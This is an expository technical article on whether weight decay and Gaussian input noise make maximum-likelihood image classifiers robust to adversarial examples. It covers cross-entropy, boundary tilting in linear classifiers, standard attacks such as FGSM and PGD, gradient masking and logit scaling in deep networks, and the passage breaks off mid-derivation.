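# Weight decay and Gaussian noise as defences against adversarial examples in classifiers trained by maximum likelihood

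## The loss, the two regularisers and the attacks

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and engineers train most of those by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives high probability to the correct labels of a set of training images. A network can fit its training images very well and label new images accurately, but still mislabel an image that someone has deliberately altered by an amount too small to see. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found such alterations for every network they tried and called the altered images adversarial examples.

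Adversarial training, the standard defence, attacks the network throughout its training, which multiplies the computation needed. An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, and Gaussian noise added to the training images both need far less. Engineers already use them against overfitting, where a network fits its training images at the expense of new ones. Whether they also make a classifier harder to fool may depend on the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) and on whether the attacker works on the network itself or on a stand-in.

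### Maximum likelihood and cross-entropy

For an input x, the last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, the logits z_1, …, z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax converts the logits into positive probabilities that sum to one. The class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, so softmax does not change the predicted class.

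Now take N independent training examples, each an image x_i with a correct label y_i. The probability that the model gives to all the labels together is the product of the terms p(y_i | x_i), and maximum likelihood picks the weights θ that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving the maximum. Flipping the sign and dividing by N gives a loss to minimise:

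L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i)

The cross-entropy between a distribution q and the model's distribution p is −Σ_k q_k log p_k. A training label puts q = 1 on the correct class y and 0 on every other, so the sum reduces to −log p_y, which is what each example contributes to L. Minimising cross-entropy is therefore the same as maximising likelihood for a softmax classifier. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) writes the loss in terms of the logits z, as −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j).

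Suppose the three logits are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The loss is −log 0.665 = 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 doesn't change the predicted class, but it raises the first probability to 0.867 and lowers the loss to 0.14 when the first class is correct. With logits of 20, 10 and 0, that loss is about 0.00005. So after the network has the right answer, training can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up the logits, and the loss itself doesn't limit how large they get.

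### The L2 penalty, weight decay and Gaussian noise

An L2 penalty pushes against that growth. It adds the squared length of the weight vector to the loss:

L(θ) + (λ′/2)‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights and λ′ sets the strength. Weight decay acts on the training step instead. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of images and moves the weights a little way downhill. With weight decay, each step also shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction λ:

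θ ← (1 − λ)θ − α∇L(θ)

where α is the learning rate. The gradient of the penalty is λ′θ, so an SGD step on the penalised loss gives (1 − αλ′)θ − α∇L(θ). The two procedures therefore coincide when λ′ = λ/α, a condition that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, set out along with the cases where it fails. At a learning rate of 0.1, a decay of 0.0005 per step corresponds to a penalty coefficient of 0.005.

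Weight decay and the penalty are not equivalent under adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. When the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's pull as well. If two weights both equal 1 and their gradients have typical sizes 0.1 and 10, the penalty pulls the second towards zero about a hundred times more weakly than the first, whereas weight decay shrinks both by the same fraction. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no choice of λ′ makes the two methods equivalent if the optimiser scales different weights differently. Their variant, AdamW, applies the shrinkage separately from the division. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) argues that momentum alone (carrying part of earlier steps over into the next) breaks the equivalence.

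Libraries and papers often call an L2 penalty "weight decay", although the two differ under Adam. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), for instance, fitted a logistic regression with Adam and an L2 penalty in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. The coefficients are also not directly comparable. Szegedy and colleagues add λΣw²/k for a layer with k units. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical value for large language models, but for a version of AdamW that multiplies the decay by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the decay shrinks each weight by 0.003 per cent per step.

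Gaussian noise injection leaves the weights alone and changes the inputs. Training replaces each image x by

x̂ = x + η, with η ~ N(0, σ²I)

which means that every pixel gets its own independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The label stays the same, and the noise is off at test time. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, use this form; the "ML loss" in their paper is a metric-learning loss, not a maximum-likelihood one.

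### What counts as an adversarial example

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that lies within distance ε of a natural input x and that the model misclassifies. This definition rests on the assumption that a change this small cannot alter what the image shows.

Studies of adversarial examples often measure the change to an image by its L2 or L∞ norm. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The images of handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset have 784 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8, while turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 in both norms. The first change is therefore smaller in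 L∞ but larger in L2, so a distortion figure is hard to interpret without its norm. Some studies use root-mean-square distortion, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels. This is 0.1 for the first change and 0.036 for the second.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A query-based attacker can only submit inputs and see either the score for every class or just the predicted label. A transfer attacker needs neither the weights nor query access, and instead makes adversarial examples on a surrogate model and tries them on the target model, hoping they will fool it too. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge, because a model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands the weaker ones, but the reverse does not hold.

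An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong label chosen in advance, such as classifying a 3 as an 8. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the success rate for a single target label is usually lower than the untargeted rate. Comparing studies therefore requires first checking which type of attack each used.

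### The attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

In FGSM, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the targeted form, which computes the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. FGSM is fast, but it explores a curved loss crudely because it takes only one straight step.

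The iterated form takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Its names include the iterative gradient sign attack (IGSA) and projected gradient descent (PGD). "Projected" means that whenever a step takes the image beyond the permitted distance from the original, the attack moves it back to the nearest permitted point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from many random points, found that the runs ended at similar loss values, and conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

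The plain gradient attack (GA) takes a single step, like FGSM, but along the gradient itself rather than its sign, so the pixels that affect the loss most change most. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), a software toolbox for running such attacks, includes versions of GA, FGSM and IGSA that tune the step size to find the smallest successful change. Even in a "targeted" run, these versions use the gradient for the original label to push the image away from the correct class, and then check whether it landed in the target class. This is a weaker attack than steering towards the target.

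L-BFGS, the attack in the 2013 paper, is named after a general-purpose optimisation routine. Given an image x and a target label l, it looks for a change r that minimises c|r| + loss(x + r, l) while keeping every pixel in its valid range. It searches over c to find a small r that still produces the label l. It is slower than the gradient-sign attacks, but it is designed to find small changes.

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is query-based and uses no gradients. At each iteration it changes a square patch at a random position in the image, obtains the class scores, and keeps the change only if the correct class's score has fallen relative to the highest score among the other classes.

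AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so it needs no tuning for a particular defence. Croce and Hein built it from two versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, another white-box attack called FAB, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. They propose it as a minimum test for any new defence.

### Two ways of scoring

One way to score a model is by its robust accuracy at a fixed limit ε, which *RobustBench* (2020) defines as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. No attack tries every change, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Another way is to find the smallest distortion that fools the model on each image and report the mean or median. This also overestimates robustness when the attack is weak, because the distortions it finds are larger than necessary.

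The two scores can disagree. Here are invented figures for two models and five images, all of which both models classify correctly before any attack:

| | Smallest successful L2 distortion, per image | Mean | Robust accuracy at ε = 1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3 | 1.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Model B | 0.4, 0.5, 2.5, 3.0, 3.6 | 2.0 | 60% | 60% |

Model A does better at a limit of 1, while Model B does better at a limit of 2 and on mean distortion. Both rankings are valid because A protects every image a little, whereas B protects three images well and two hardly at all.

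The ranking of real models can also change with the perturbation limit. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied the limit in AutoAttack evaluations on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, and found that 17 defences moved at least five places under the L2 norm. They prefer to compare whole curves of robust accuracy against the limit. Galloway and colleagues argued for much the same in 2018, because reporting a single score encourages researchers to fit a defence to a single threat. A mean distortion calculated only over the images on which the attack succeeded leaves out the rest, so it should be reported with the success rate.

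### Gradient masking

An attack may fail because no adversarial example lies nearby, or only because the attack could not find one. The second happens under gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the model's gradients are useless for finding them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine defences from one leading conference relied on gradient masking.

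The three logits from earlier show one way a gradient-based attack can fail. The cross-entropy loss has a useful gradient when the logits are 2, 1 and 0. Multiplying them by a thousand leaves the decision the same, but the first probability then rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0, so FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with almost every entry of its gradient equal to zero. PGD on the cross-entropy loss achieved little against it until they divided the logits by a constant, which changes none of the model's decisions. One of the PGD versions in AutoAttack avoids this problem by using a ratio of logit differences as its loss. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the basic form of that ratio is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5, and multiplying the logits by a thousand doesn't change it.

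A network trained without weight decay may have larger logits than one trained with it, and a cross-entropy attack may then fail on the first network for numerical reasons alone. Comparing the two would understate any benefit of weight decay. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists randomness at test time among the causes of useless gradients. This cause does not apply to noise added only during training, because the trained network is deterministic.

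### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two levels:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of permitted changes and E is the average over the data. The inner step attacks the current network, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images that the attack produced. The examples have to be fresh, because changing the weights also changes which inputs fool the network. Goodfellow and colleagues made this practical by generating the examples with FGSM; L-BFGS had been too expensive for extensive experiments.

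Training against stronger attacks again requires much more computation. Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so training against a ten-step attack takes about eleven such pairs of passes per update, compared with one in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues also found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, which increases the computation further.

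Weight decay requires one multiplication per weight at each step, and Gaussian noise requires one random number per pixel. Neither requires running an attack during training or choosing in advance the norm and limit that will bound an attacker's perturbations. Because both add so little computation, even partial protection would be worth having, provided it holds up against attacks that masked gradients cannot stop.

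## How an L2 penalty moves the boundary of a linear classifier

A linear classifier separates two classes of images with one flat boundary. The size of the smallest change that fools it on a given image is the distance from that image to the boundary, which can be calculated with a formula instead of searching for an attack. Tanay and Griffin (2018) used this distance in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* to analyse the L2 penalty, and concluded that the penalty controls the angle of the boundary. A badly angled boundary can classify the training images well while passing very close to nearly all of them.

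### How the weight norm scales the loss

The classifier gives an image x the score

s(x) = w · x + b

where w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant, the bias. A positive score means class J and a negative score means class I. If the label y is +1 for J and −1 for I, then y s(x) is positive whenever the classifier is right. With two classes, the maximum-likelihood loss simplifies to ln(1 + e^(−y s(x))), the softplus loss, and training with it is logistic regression. A support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss instead, max(1 − y s(x), 0), which is zero once y s(x) reaches 1.

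The score is also a distance, multiplied by the length of the weight vector:

s(x) = ‖w‖ d(x)

Here d(x) is the Euclidean distance from the image to the boundary, with a sign that shows which side the image is on. Doubling w and b doubles every score but does not move the boundary. So small weights do not in themselves make a classifier robust, as Galloway and colleagues also point out. The norm matters only during training, when the loss on an image is a function of ‖w‖ × y d(x), so the norm determines how much each image influences the boundary.

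Take two images that each lie at distance 1 from the boundary, one on the correct side and one on the wrong side. If ‖w‖ = 10, their softplus losses are 0.00005 and 10.00005, so almost all of the loss comes from the misclassified image. If ‖w‖ = 0.1, the losses are 0.644 and 0.744, and moving the boundary slightly away from either image lowers the loss by nearly the same amount. In the two extremes, the average loss over n training images becomes:

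- large norm: ‖w‖ × (1/n) Σ |d(x)|, summed over the misclassified images only
- small norm: ln 2 − ½‖w‖ × (1/n) Σ y d(x), summed over all the images

The hinge loss behaves in the same way, with 1 in place of both ln 2 and ½. When the norm is large, training reduces the total distance of misclassified images from the boundary, which is close to reducing the training error. When the norm is small, training increases the average of y d(x), which is the adversarial distance. Increasing λ in an L2 penalty λ‖w‖² moves training from the first objective towards the second, because it keeps the norm smaller.

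### Adversarial distance and tilt

The adversarial distance depends on just one property of the boundary. Suppose the two classes have equally many training images, with mean images (centroids) i and j, and let ŵ be the weight vector scaled to length 1. The average of y d(x) over class J is ŵ · j + b/‖w‖. Over class I it is −ŵ · i − b/‖w‖. Averaging the two cancels the bias:

adversarial distance = ½ ŵ · (j − i) = ½ ‖j − i‖ cos θ

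where θ is the angle between the weight vector and the line that joins the centroids. A nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer mean, has θ = 0. No linear classifier has a greater adversarial distance, and every other one loses some of it by tilting away from that position.

If the centroids are 10 apart, the adversarial distance is 5 at a tilt of 0 degrees, 4.3 at 30 degrees, 2.5 at 60 degrees and about 0.87 at 80 degrees. A moderate tilt therefore reduces the distance only slightly, and most of the reduction comes as the angle approaches 90 degrees, where the boundary runs almost parallel to the line between the centroids.

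Because the bias cancels, a boundary can have the maximum adversarial distance and still be useless. Shifting the untilted boundary sideways until one centroid is 12 units away on the correct side and the other is 2 units away on the wrong side leaves the average at (12 − 2)/2 = 5, but the classifier now mislabels most or all of one class. Tanay and Griffin saw this with real digits. Their most heavily penalised SVM for telling 1s from 8s had a badly placed boundary and very high training and test errors. Adversarial distance is therefore useful only when considered with the error rate.

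Training can produce a steeply tilted boundary partly because some tilts have little effect on classification. Images hardly vary in some directions of image space, such as the brightness of corner pixels that are nearly always black, so tilting the boundary towards one of these directions moves few images to the other side. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, calculated the effect for normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the images. If the low-variance direction is at right angles to the line between the centroids, the same tilt reduces the adversarial distance by 84%.

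### How one noisy image tilts the boundary

A strongly tilted boundary can persist because tilting it can have little effect on how well the classifier fits the training data, and a single unusual training image is enough to produce the tilt. Suppose images have only two coordinates. Class J has 1,000 images spread along the horizontal axis from 3 to 7, and class I has 1,000 spread from −7 to −3, so the centroids are 10 apart. Now add an image at (6, −0.3) and label it I. It lies among the class J images and differs from those around it only by a small vertical offset.

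A vertical boundary at 0 classifies every image correctly except the new one. To classify that one correctly as well using the offset of 0.3, the boundary must tilt by at least 84 degrees. This tilt reduces the adversarial distance for all 2,000 ordinary images from 5 to 0.5 or less.

The penalty strength λ determines whether the boundary tilts to fit the odd image. With the hinge loss, the smallest weights that bring the loss on every image to zero are (1/3, 10), which have a squared norm of about 100 and tilt the boundary by 88 degrees. The weights (1/3, 0) leave the boundary upright and do not fit the odd image. Their squared norm is 0.11, and their loss of 3 on that image adds 0.0015 to the average loss over the training set. At λ = 0.000001, fitting the odd image increases the penalty by 0.0001, which is less than 0.0015, so the tilted boundary gives the lower sum of loss and penalty.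 At λ = 0.0001, the increase is 0.01, and the upright boundary gives the lower sum.

Tanay and Griffin produced the same effect in 10,000 dimensions. They made images of 100 by 100 pixels in which the left half was random noise and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class found the nearest-centroid boundary. To cross it, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would also place such an image between the two classes, so this linear classifier had no adversarial examples in any useful sense.

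They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. Any rule that generalises will misclassify half of these images, so the best achievable error is 2.5%. With regularisation, the SVM had a training error of 2.2% and a tilt of about 3 degrees. Without it, the SVM fitted every noise image, giving zero training error and a tilt of about 87 degrees. The changes needed to fool the unregularised SVM were barely visible and looked like random noise, much like those that fool deep networks.

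An SVM without regularisation maximises the distance from the boundary to the nearest training images. This did not make the classifier robust in this experiment, because the nearest images were the corrupted ones, and moving the boundary away from them brought it close to all the others. *Average Margin Regularization for Classifiers* (2018) derives a bound in which accuracy depends on a trade-off between the minimum and the average margin, then adds a term to the training objective that rewards a larger average margin.

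### What the penalty costs in accuracy

Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on every pair of MNIST digits, with 3,000 images per class and 81 values of λ between 0.1 and 10 million. Training error was lowest when λ was small, but adversarial distance was highest when λ was large, and test error was lowest in between. How far the boundary tilted also depended on how hard the two digits were to separate, so Tanay and Griffin suggest comparing the classifier for 7s and 9s with the one for 0s and 1s.

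In their 2016 experiments on 3s and 7s, the tilt rose from about 4 degrees at the strongest of seven regularisation settings to about 83 degrees at the weakest, which cuts the adversarial distance to roughly an eighth. At the three weakest settings, the training error approached zero while the test error rose. Some regularisation therefore improves both accuracy and robustness, because it removes tilt that came only from overfitting. Regularisation stronger than the setting with the lowest test error can increase the adversarial distance further, but only if it lowers accuracy.

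Szegedy and colleagues had already measured something similar for a maximum-likelihood loss. They trained three linear softmax classifiers on all ten MNIST digits and used L-BFGS to find the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero. They reported root-mean-square distortion, and the last column gives the equivalent L2 norm.

| Weight-decay coefficient | Training error | Test error | Average distortion (root mean square) | Average distortion (L2) |
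|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |

Going from the weakest penalty to the middle one increased the distortion needed to fool the classifier by about 60% and lowered test accuracy by two percentage points. The next increase in the penalty raised the distortion by another 40% and lowered accuracy by more than ten points. Even with the strongest penalty, which the researchers chose as an extreme case, they could fool the classifier on every training image.

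The benefit also depends on how the images are preprocessed, because the penalty applies to the weights on the preprocessed inputs. Tanay and Griffin repeated the 3-versus-7 experiment after two common kinds of preprocessing, each time choosing the regularisation that gave the best accuracy. Pixelwise normalisation, which rescales every pixel to a similar spread, gave a test error of 1.2% and a tilt of about 86 degrees. PCA whitening, which does the same for the main directions of variation in the data, gave a test error of 1.5% and a tilt of practically 90 degrees. After whitening, an image and its adversarial counterpart were about 10⁻¹⁸ apart, so almost any disturbance, random or deliberate, could change the label.

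When inputs are normalised, a large weight on an original pixel can incur only a small penalty. If a pixel's standard deviation is 0.001, a weight of 1 on the normalised pixel is equivalent to a weight of 1,000 on the original, but the penalty is calculated from the weight of 1. The classifier can therefore use low-variance directions with little penalty, and tilting the boundary in these directions does the most harm. Engineers routinely normalise their inputs, so this seriously limits any claim that an L2 penalty protects the original pixels.

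### Which perturbations match which penalty

For SVMs, the connection between a penalty and robustness is an exact theorem. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, considered an adversary who may move every training image x_k by some δ_k, as long as the sizes of all the moves add up to no more than c. If no linear boundary separates the training set perfectly, then minimising the worst-case total hinge loss under this adversary is the same as minimising

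c‖w‖ + Σ max(1 − y_k s(x_k), 0)

which is an ordinary SVM with a penalty on the norm of its weights.

Moving an image by δ changes its score by at most ‖w‖ times the size of δ, and the hinge loss never rises faster than the score falls. The adversary can therefore add at most c‖w‖ to the total loss. Since the data are not separable, at least one image is misclassified, and its hinge loss rises by exactly as much as its score falls. An adversary who uses the entire budget on that image can add exactly c‖w‖, so this is the worst-case increase.

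For this to work, the size of δ has to be in the dual norm of the one in the penalty, meaning the largest value of w · δ over all w with norm at most 1. The L2 norm is its own dual, while L1 (the sum of absolute values) and L∞ are dual to each other:

| Penalty on the weights | Matching measure of the perturbation |
|---|---|
| L2 norm | L2 norm |
| L1 norm | L∞ norm |

An L2 penalty thus corresponds to an adversary whose perturbations are bounded in L2 norm, whereas FGSM bounds them in L∞ norm. The theorem uses the norm rather than its square, but Xu and colleagues note that the two are equivalent after a change of constant.

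The theorem gives a weaker guarantee than it may appear to, because its adversary has one budget for the entire training set, while an ordinary attacker can change each image by up to ε. With 6,000 training images, a budget of c = 6 averages 0.001 per image. Giving each image its own budget of c would make the potential damage, and hence the matching penalty, up to 6,000 times larger. Xu and colleagues consider that overly conservative because it assumes a worst-case disturbance to every image at once, but an attack on a test set does disturb every image in this way.

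The equality also relies on the hinge loss. The softplus loss rises a little more slowly than the score falls, so in logistic regression the adversary always raises the loss by a little less than c‖w‖. Penalised maximum likelihood therefore minimises a slight overestimate of the worst-case loss. *A Simple Geometric Interpretation of SVM using Stochastic Adversaries* (2012) extends the idea to random adversarial perturbations. With two classes it again recovers the SVM, but with more classes the matching penalty is on the largest of the classes' weight norms.

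### Weight decay scales the loss, adversarial training shifts it

Adversarial training of a linear classifier also has a simple form. Under an L2 limit ε, the worst change moves an image straight towards the boundary by ε, so y d(x) becomes y d(x) − ε. The loss on each image is then a function of

‖w‖ × (y d(x) − ε)

Galloway and colleagues read the difference off this formula: weight decay changes the multiplier, while adversarial training subtracts a constant from every distance.

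With ‖w‖ = 10, a correctly classified image at distance 1 from the boundary has a softplus loss of 0.00005. Shrinking the norm to 1 raises the loss to 0.31, as does keeping the norm at 10 and training with ε = 0.9, so the image now influences training in both cases. But the two changes have opposite effects on how much outliers matter. For an image at distance 1 on the wrong side, shrinking the norm reduces the loss from 10 to 1.3, whereas training with ε = 0.9 raises it to 19.

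Adversarial training also fails if ε exceeds the distance from most images to the boundary, because it then moves nearly all the data to the wrong side. Galloway and colleagues found that logistic regression on MNIST 3s and 7s failed to train at ε = 0.5. Too much weight decay causes underfitting, but it doesn't move any image across the boundary. They concluded that weight decay is the sounder tool, and that adversarial training should adapt ε to each image.

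FGSM shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training places an L1 penalty inside the loss. In experiments by Galloway and colleagues at ε = 0.25, this penalty did not fade during training, because most images stayed on the part of the loss curve where the shift works like an ordinary L1 penalty. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected it to fade once the classifier became confident, unlike an ordinary L1 penalty.

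### The 3-versus-7 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues used logistic regression to tell MNIST 3s from 7s and attacked it with FGSM at ε = 0.25. They reported an error of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under attack. Galloway and colleagues used the same model, task and attack. They started the weights at the average 3 minus the average 7, which is the nearest-centroid direction, and then trained for 10,000 steps with an L2 coefficient of 0.05. The error under attack fell to 59%, while the clean error rose to about 4%. Gradient masking cannot explain the lower error under attack, because FGSM is the strongest possible attack on a linear classifier within its L∞ limit.

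Their other runs help to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the starting point:

| Logistic regression on 3s and 7s | Clean error | FGSM error, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of Goodfellow and colleagues | 1.6% | 99% |
| Centroid direction, no further training | 5.2% | 60% |
| Centroid start, then L2 penalty of 0.05 | 4% | 59% |
| Random start, L2 penalty of 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
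| Random start, L1 penalty of 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| FGSM training at ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

The centroid start accounts for 39 of the 40 points gained, so the 59% figure is weak evidence for the penalty. The run from a random start is better evidence, because the L2 penalty reduced the error from 99% to 64% without the help of a centroid start. The tilt analysis predicts this reduction, since a strong penalty should turn the boundary towards the nearest-centroid position.

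The L1 penalty did considerably better than L2, as one would expect against an L∞ attack, because L1 is the dual norm of L∞. Raising the L1 coefficient to 32 cut the error under attack to 25%.

The results for adversarial training support Galloway and colleagues' objection to single scores. Adversarial training beat the L2 penalty by a wide margin against FGSM, but setting about 20 well-chosen pixels to full brightness defeated the resulting model. The model trained with an L2 penalty held up reasonably well against both attacks, and the undefended model withstood the pixel attack but not FGSM. However, the researchers picked the pixels by looking at the largest weights of models tuned for L∞ robustness, which may make the L2 model look more robust than it is. A fair comparison would use a separate pixel attack designed for each classifier.

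A change of 0.25 to every pixel is also large for one that is supposed to be invisible. In the altered images from the L2 model, a faint average 3 is visible over each 7, and a faint average 7 over each 3. Galloway and colleagues consider some of these images ambiguous even to people, so part of the remaining 59% may reflect images that look like something between the two digits.

### Is linearity itself the cause?

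The tilt analysis conflicts with a well-known explanation of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause them, because many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the score. If an attacker changes each of n pixels by ε in the worst direction, and the weights have average magnitude m, the score changes by εmn. With ε = 0.1 and m = 0.1, the change is 7.8 for an MNIST image of 784 pixels and 400 for an image of 40,000 pixels. By this argument, classifiers should be more vulnerable on images with more pixels.

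Tanay and Griffin replied that the score of the unaltered image also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio of the change in score to the score itself stays the same. They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels. The SVMs at both sizes had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test images took an L2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, which is a root-mean-square change of 0.16 per pixel in both cases. As a second counterexample, a linear classifier for the black-and-white half-images had no adversarial examples in 10,000 dimensions.

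Goodfellow and colleagues found that the FGSM perturbation for 3s and 7s had no recognisable connection to either digit. Galloway and colleagues attribute this to the sign operation, which turns near-zero weights around the edge of the image into full-strength noise. When they used the gradient itself, the average digits became visible in the perturbation, and the attack achieved almost the same error (58.9% instead of 59.1%) with less L2 distortion.

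These replies refute the claim that linearity and a high pixel count are enough by themselves, but dimension can still matter. Enlarging a digit adds pixels but hardly any new kinds of variation, so the test doesn't show what happens with images that are more varied as well as larger. In *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, Tanay (2018) argues that when images have many pixels but vary little in most directions, a linear classifier has more room to tilt its boundary and fit its training set perfectly. On this account, high dimension allows the boundary to tilt, overfitting causes the tilt, and an L2 penalty on the pixel weights limits it. A multilayer network has a curved boundary with no single angle to correct, so experiments are needed to determine whether weight decay helps there.

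## Weight decay in deep networks

As in the linear analysis, the scale of a deep network's weights affects how much each image influences training. This effect grows with the number of layers.

### Scaling the weights scales the logits

Many image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Write φ for this function. A network with l layers and no biases computes its logits as

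z(x) = W_l φ(W_{l−1} φ( … φ(W_1 x)))

where W_1, …, W_l are the weight matrices of the layers. For any positive c, φ(ca) = cφ(a), so each layer passes on whatever factor it receives from the layer below and contributes its own. Multiplying every weight by c therefore multiplies the logits by c^l. Shrinking all the weights by 10% multiplies the logits by 0.9⁴ = 0.656 in a four-layer network, and by 0.034 in a network of 32 layers.

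Galloway et al. and Tanay and Griffin both interpret this factor as a softmax temperature, which divides the logits before softmax turns them into probabilities. In the four-layer network, the temperature rises from 1 to 1.52. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.31, 0.66 and 0, and the probability of the first class falls from 0.665 to 0.559, but it remains the most probable class. Rescaling leaves the most probable class unchanged for every image, including adversarial ones, so the rescaled network makes the same mistakes as the original.

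The rescaled network also has a smaller Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which its output can change with its input. Some researchers have tried to make networks robust by keeping this constant small, but Galloway and colleagues argue that a small constant means little by itself, because rescaling is enough to reduce it.

Any benefit must therefore come from further training on the rescaled loss. The gradient of an image's loss with respect to the logits depends on 1 − p_y, the total probability that the network gives to the wrong classes. With logits of 20, 10 and 0 and the first class correct, this probability is 0.000045. Shrinking the weights of the four-layer network by 10% raises it to 0.0014, about 31 times as much. An image that had almost no effect on training then influences the decision boundary again, and training can move the boundary further away from it.

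Tanay and Griffin connect this to the linear case. In a small region around an image, the same ReLUs stay active, so a network with a single output behaves like a linear classifier there. Its score is

s(x) = ‖∇ₓs‖ d(x)

where ∇ₓs is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, and d(x) is the distance to the boundary that this local linear classifier would have. The norm of the gradient replaces the norm of the weight vector. It varies from image to image, however, whereas weight decay has one coefficient for all of them. The distance is also only an estimate, because the real boundary may bend towards the image.

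Galloway and colleagues group weight decay with other methods that change how much each image contributes to the loss. These include label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits directly. If only the temperature mattered, logit squeezing should protect a network about as well as weight decay does.

### Batch normalisation removes most of the scaling

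Many modern image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the input of each unit to a fixed mean and spread over the current batch of images. If the weights feeding such a unit shrink by 10%, the normalisation cancels the change, so decay in these layers doesn't change the logits. Weight decay can still affect the temperature through layers without normalisation, usually including the last one, and through the scale factors that batch normalisation learns. Galloway and colleagues exclude networks with batch normalisation from their derivation.

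Decay works differently in normalised layers, because multiplying their weights by c doesn't change the output. It does divide the gradient with respect to those weights by c, so halving the weights doubles the gradient. The weights are also half as long, so each step turns them about four times as far. Decay therefore acts much like a higher learning rate in these layers, which may or may not help against an attacker.

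Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, studied such effects on training more generally and found that decay slows the growth of the loss's curvature. In one network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the curvature settled at about 80, whereas a simple quadratic analysis predicts almost 100. However, they measured curvature with respect to the weights, and lower curvature there does not necessarily make the loss flatter with respect to the pixels.

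### Smaller logits change the attack as well

The scale of the logits also complicates the measurement of robustness. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels, which is a weighted sum over the wrong classes:

∇ₓL = Σ_{k≠y} p_k (∇ₓz_k − ∇ₓz_y)

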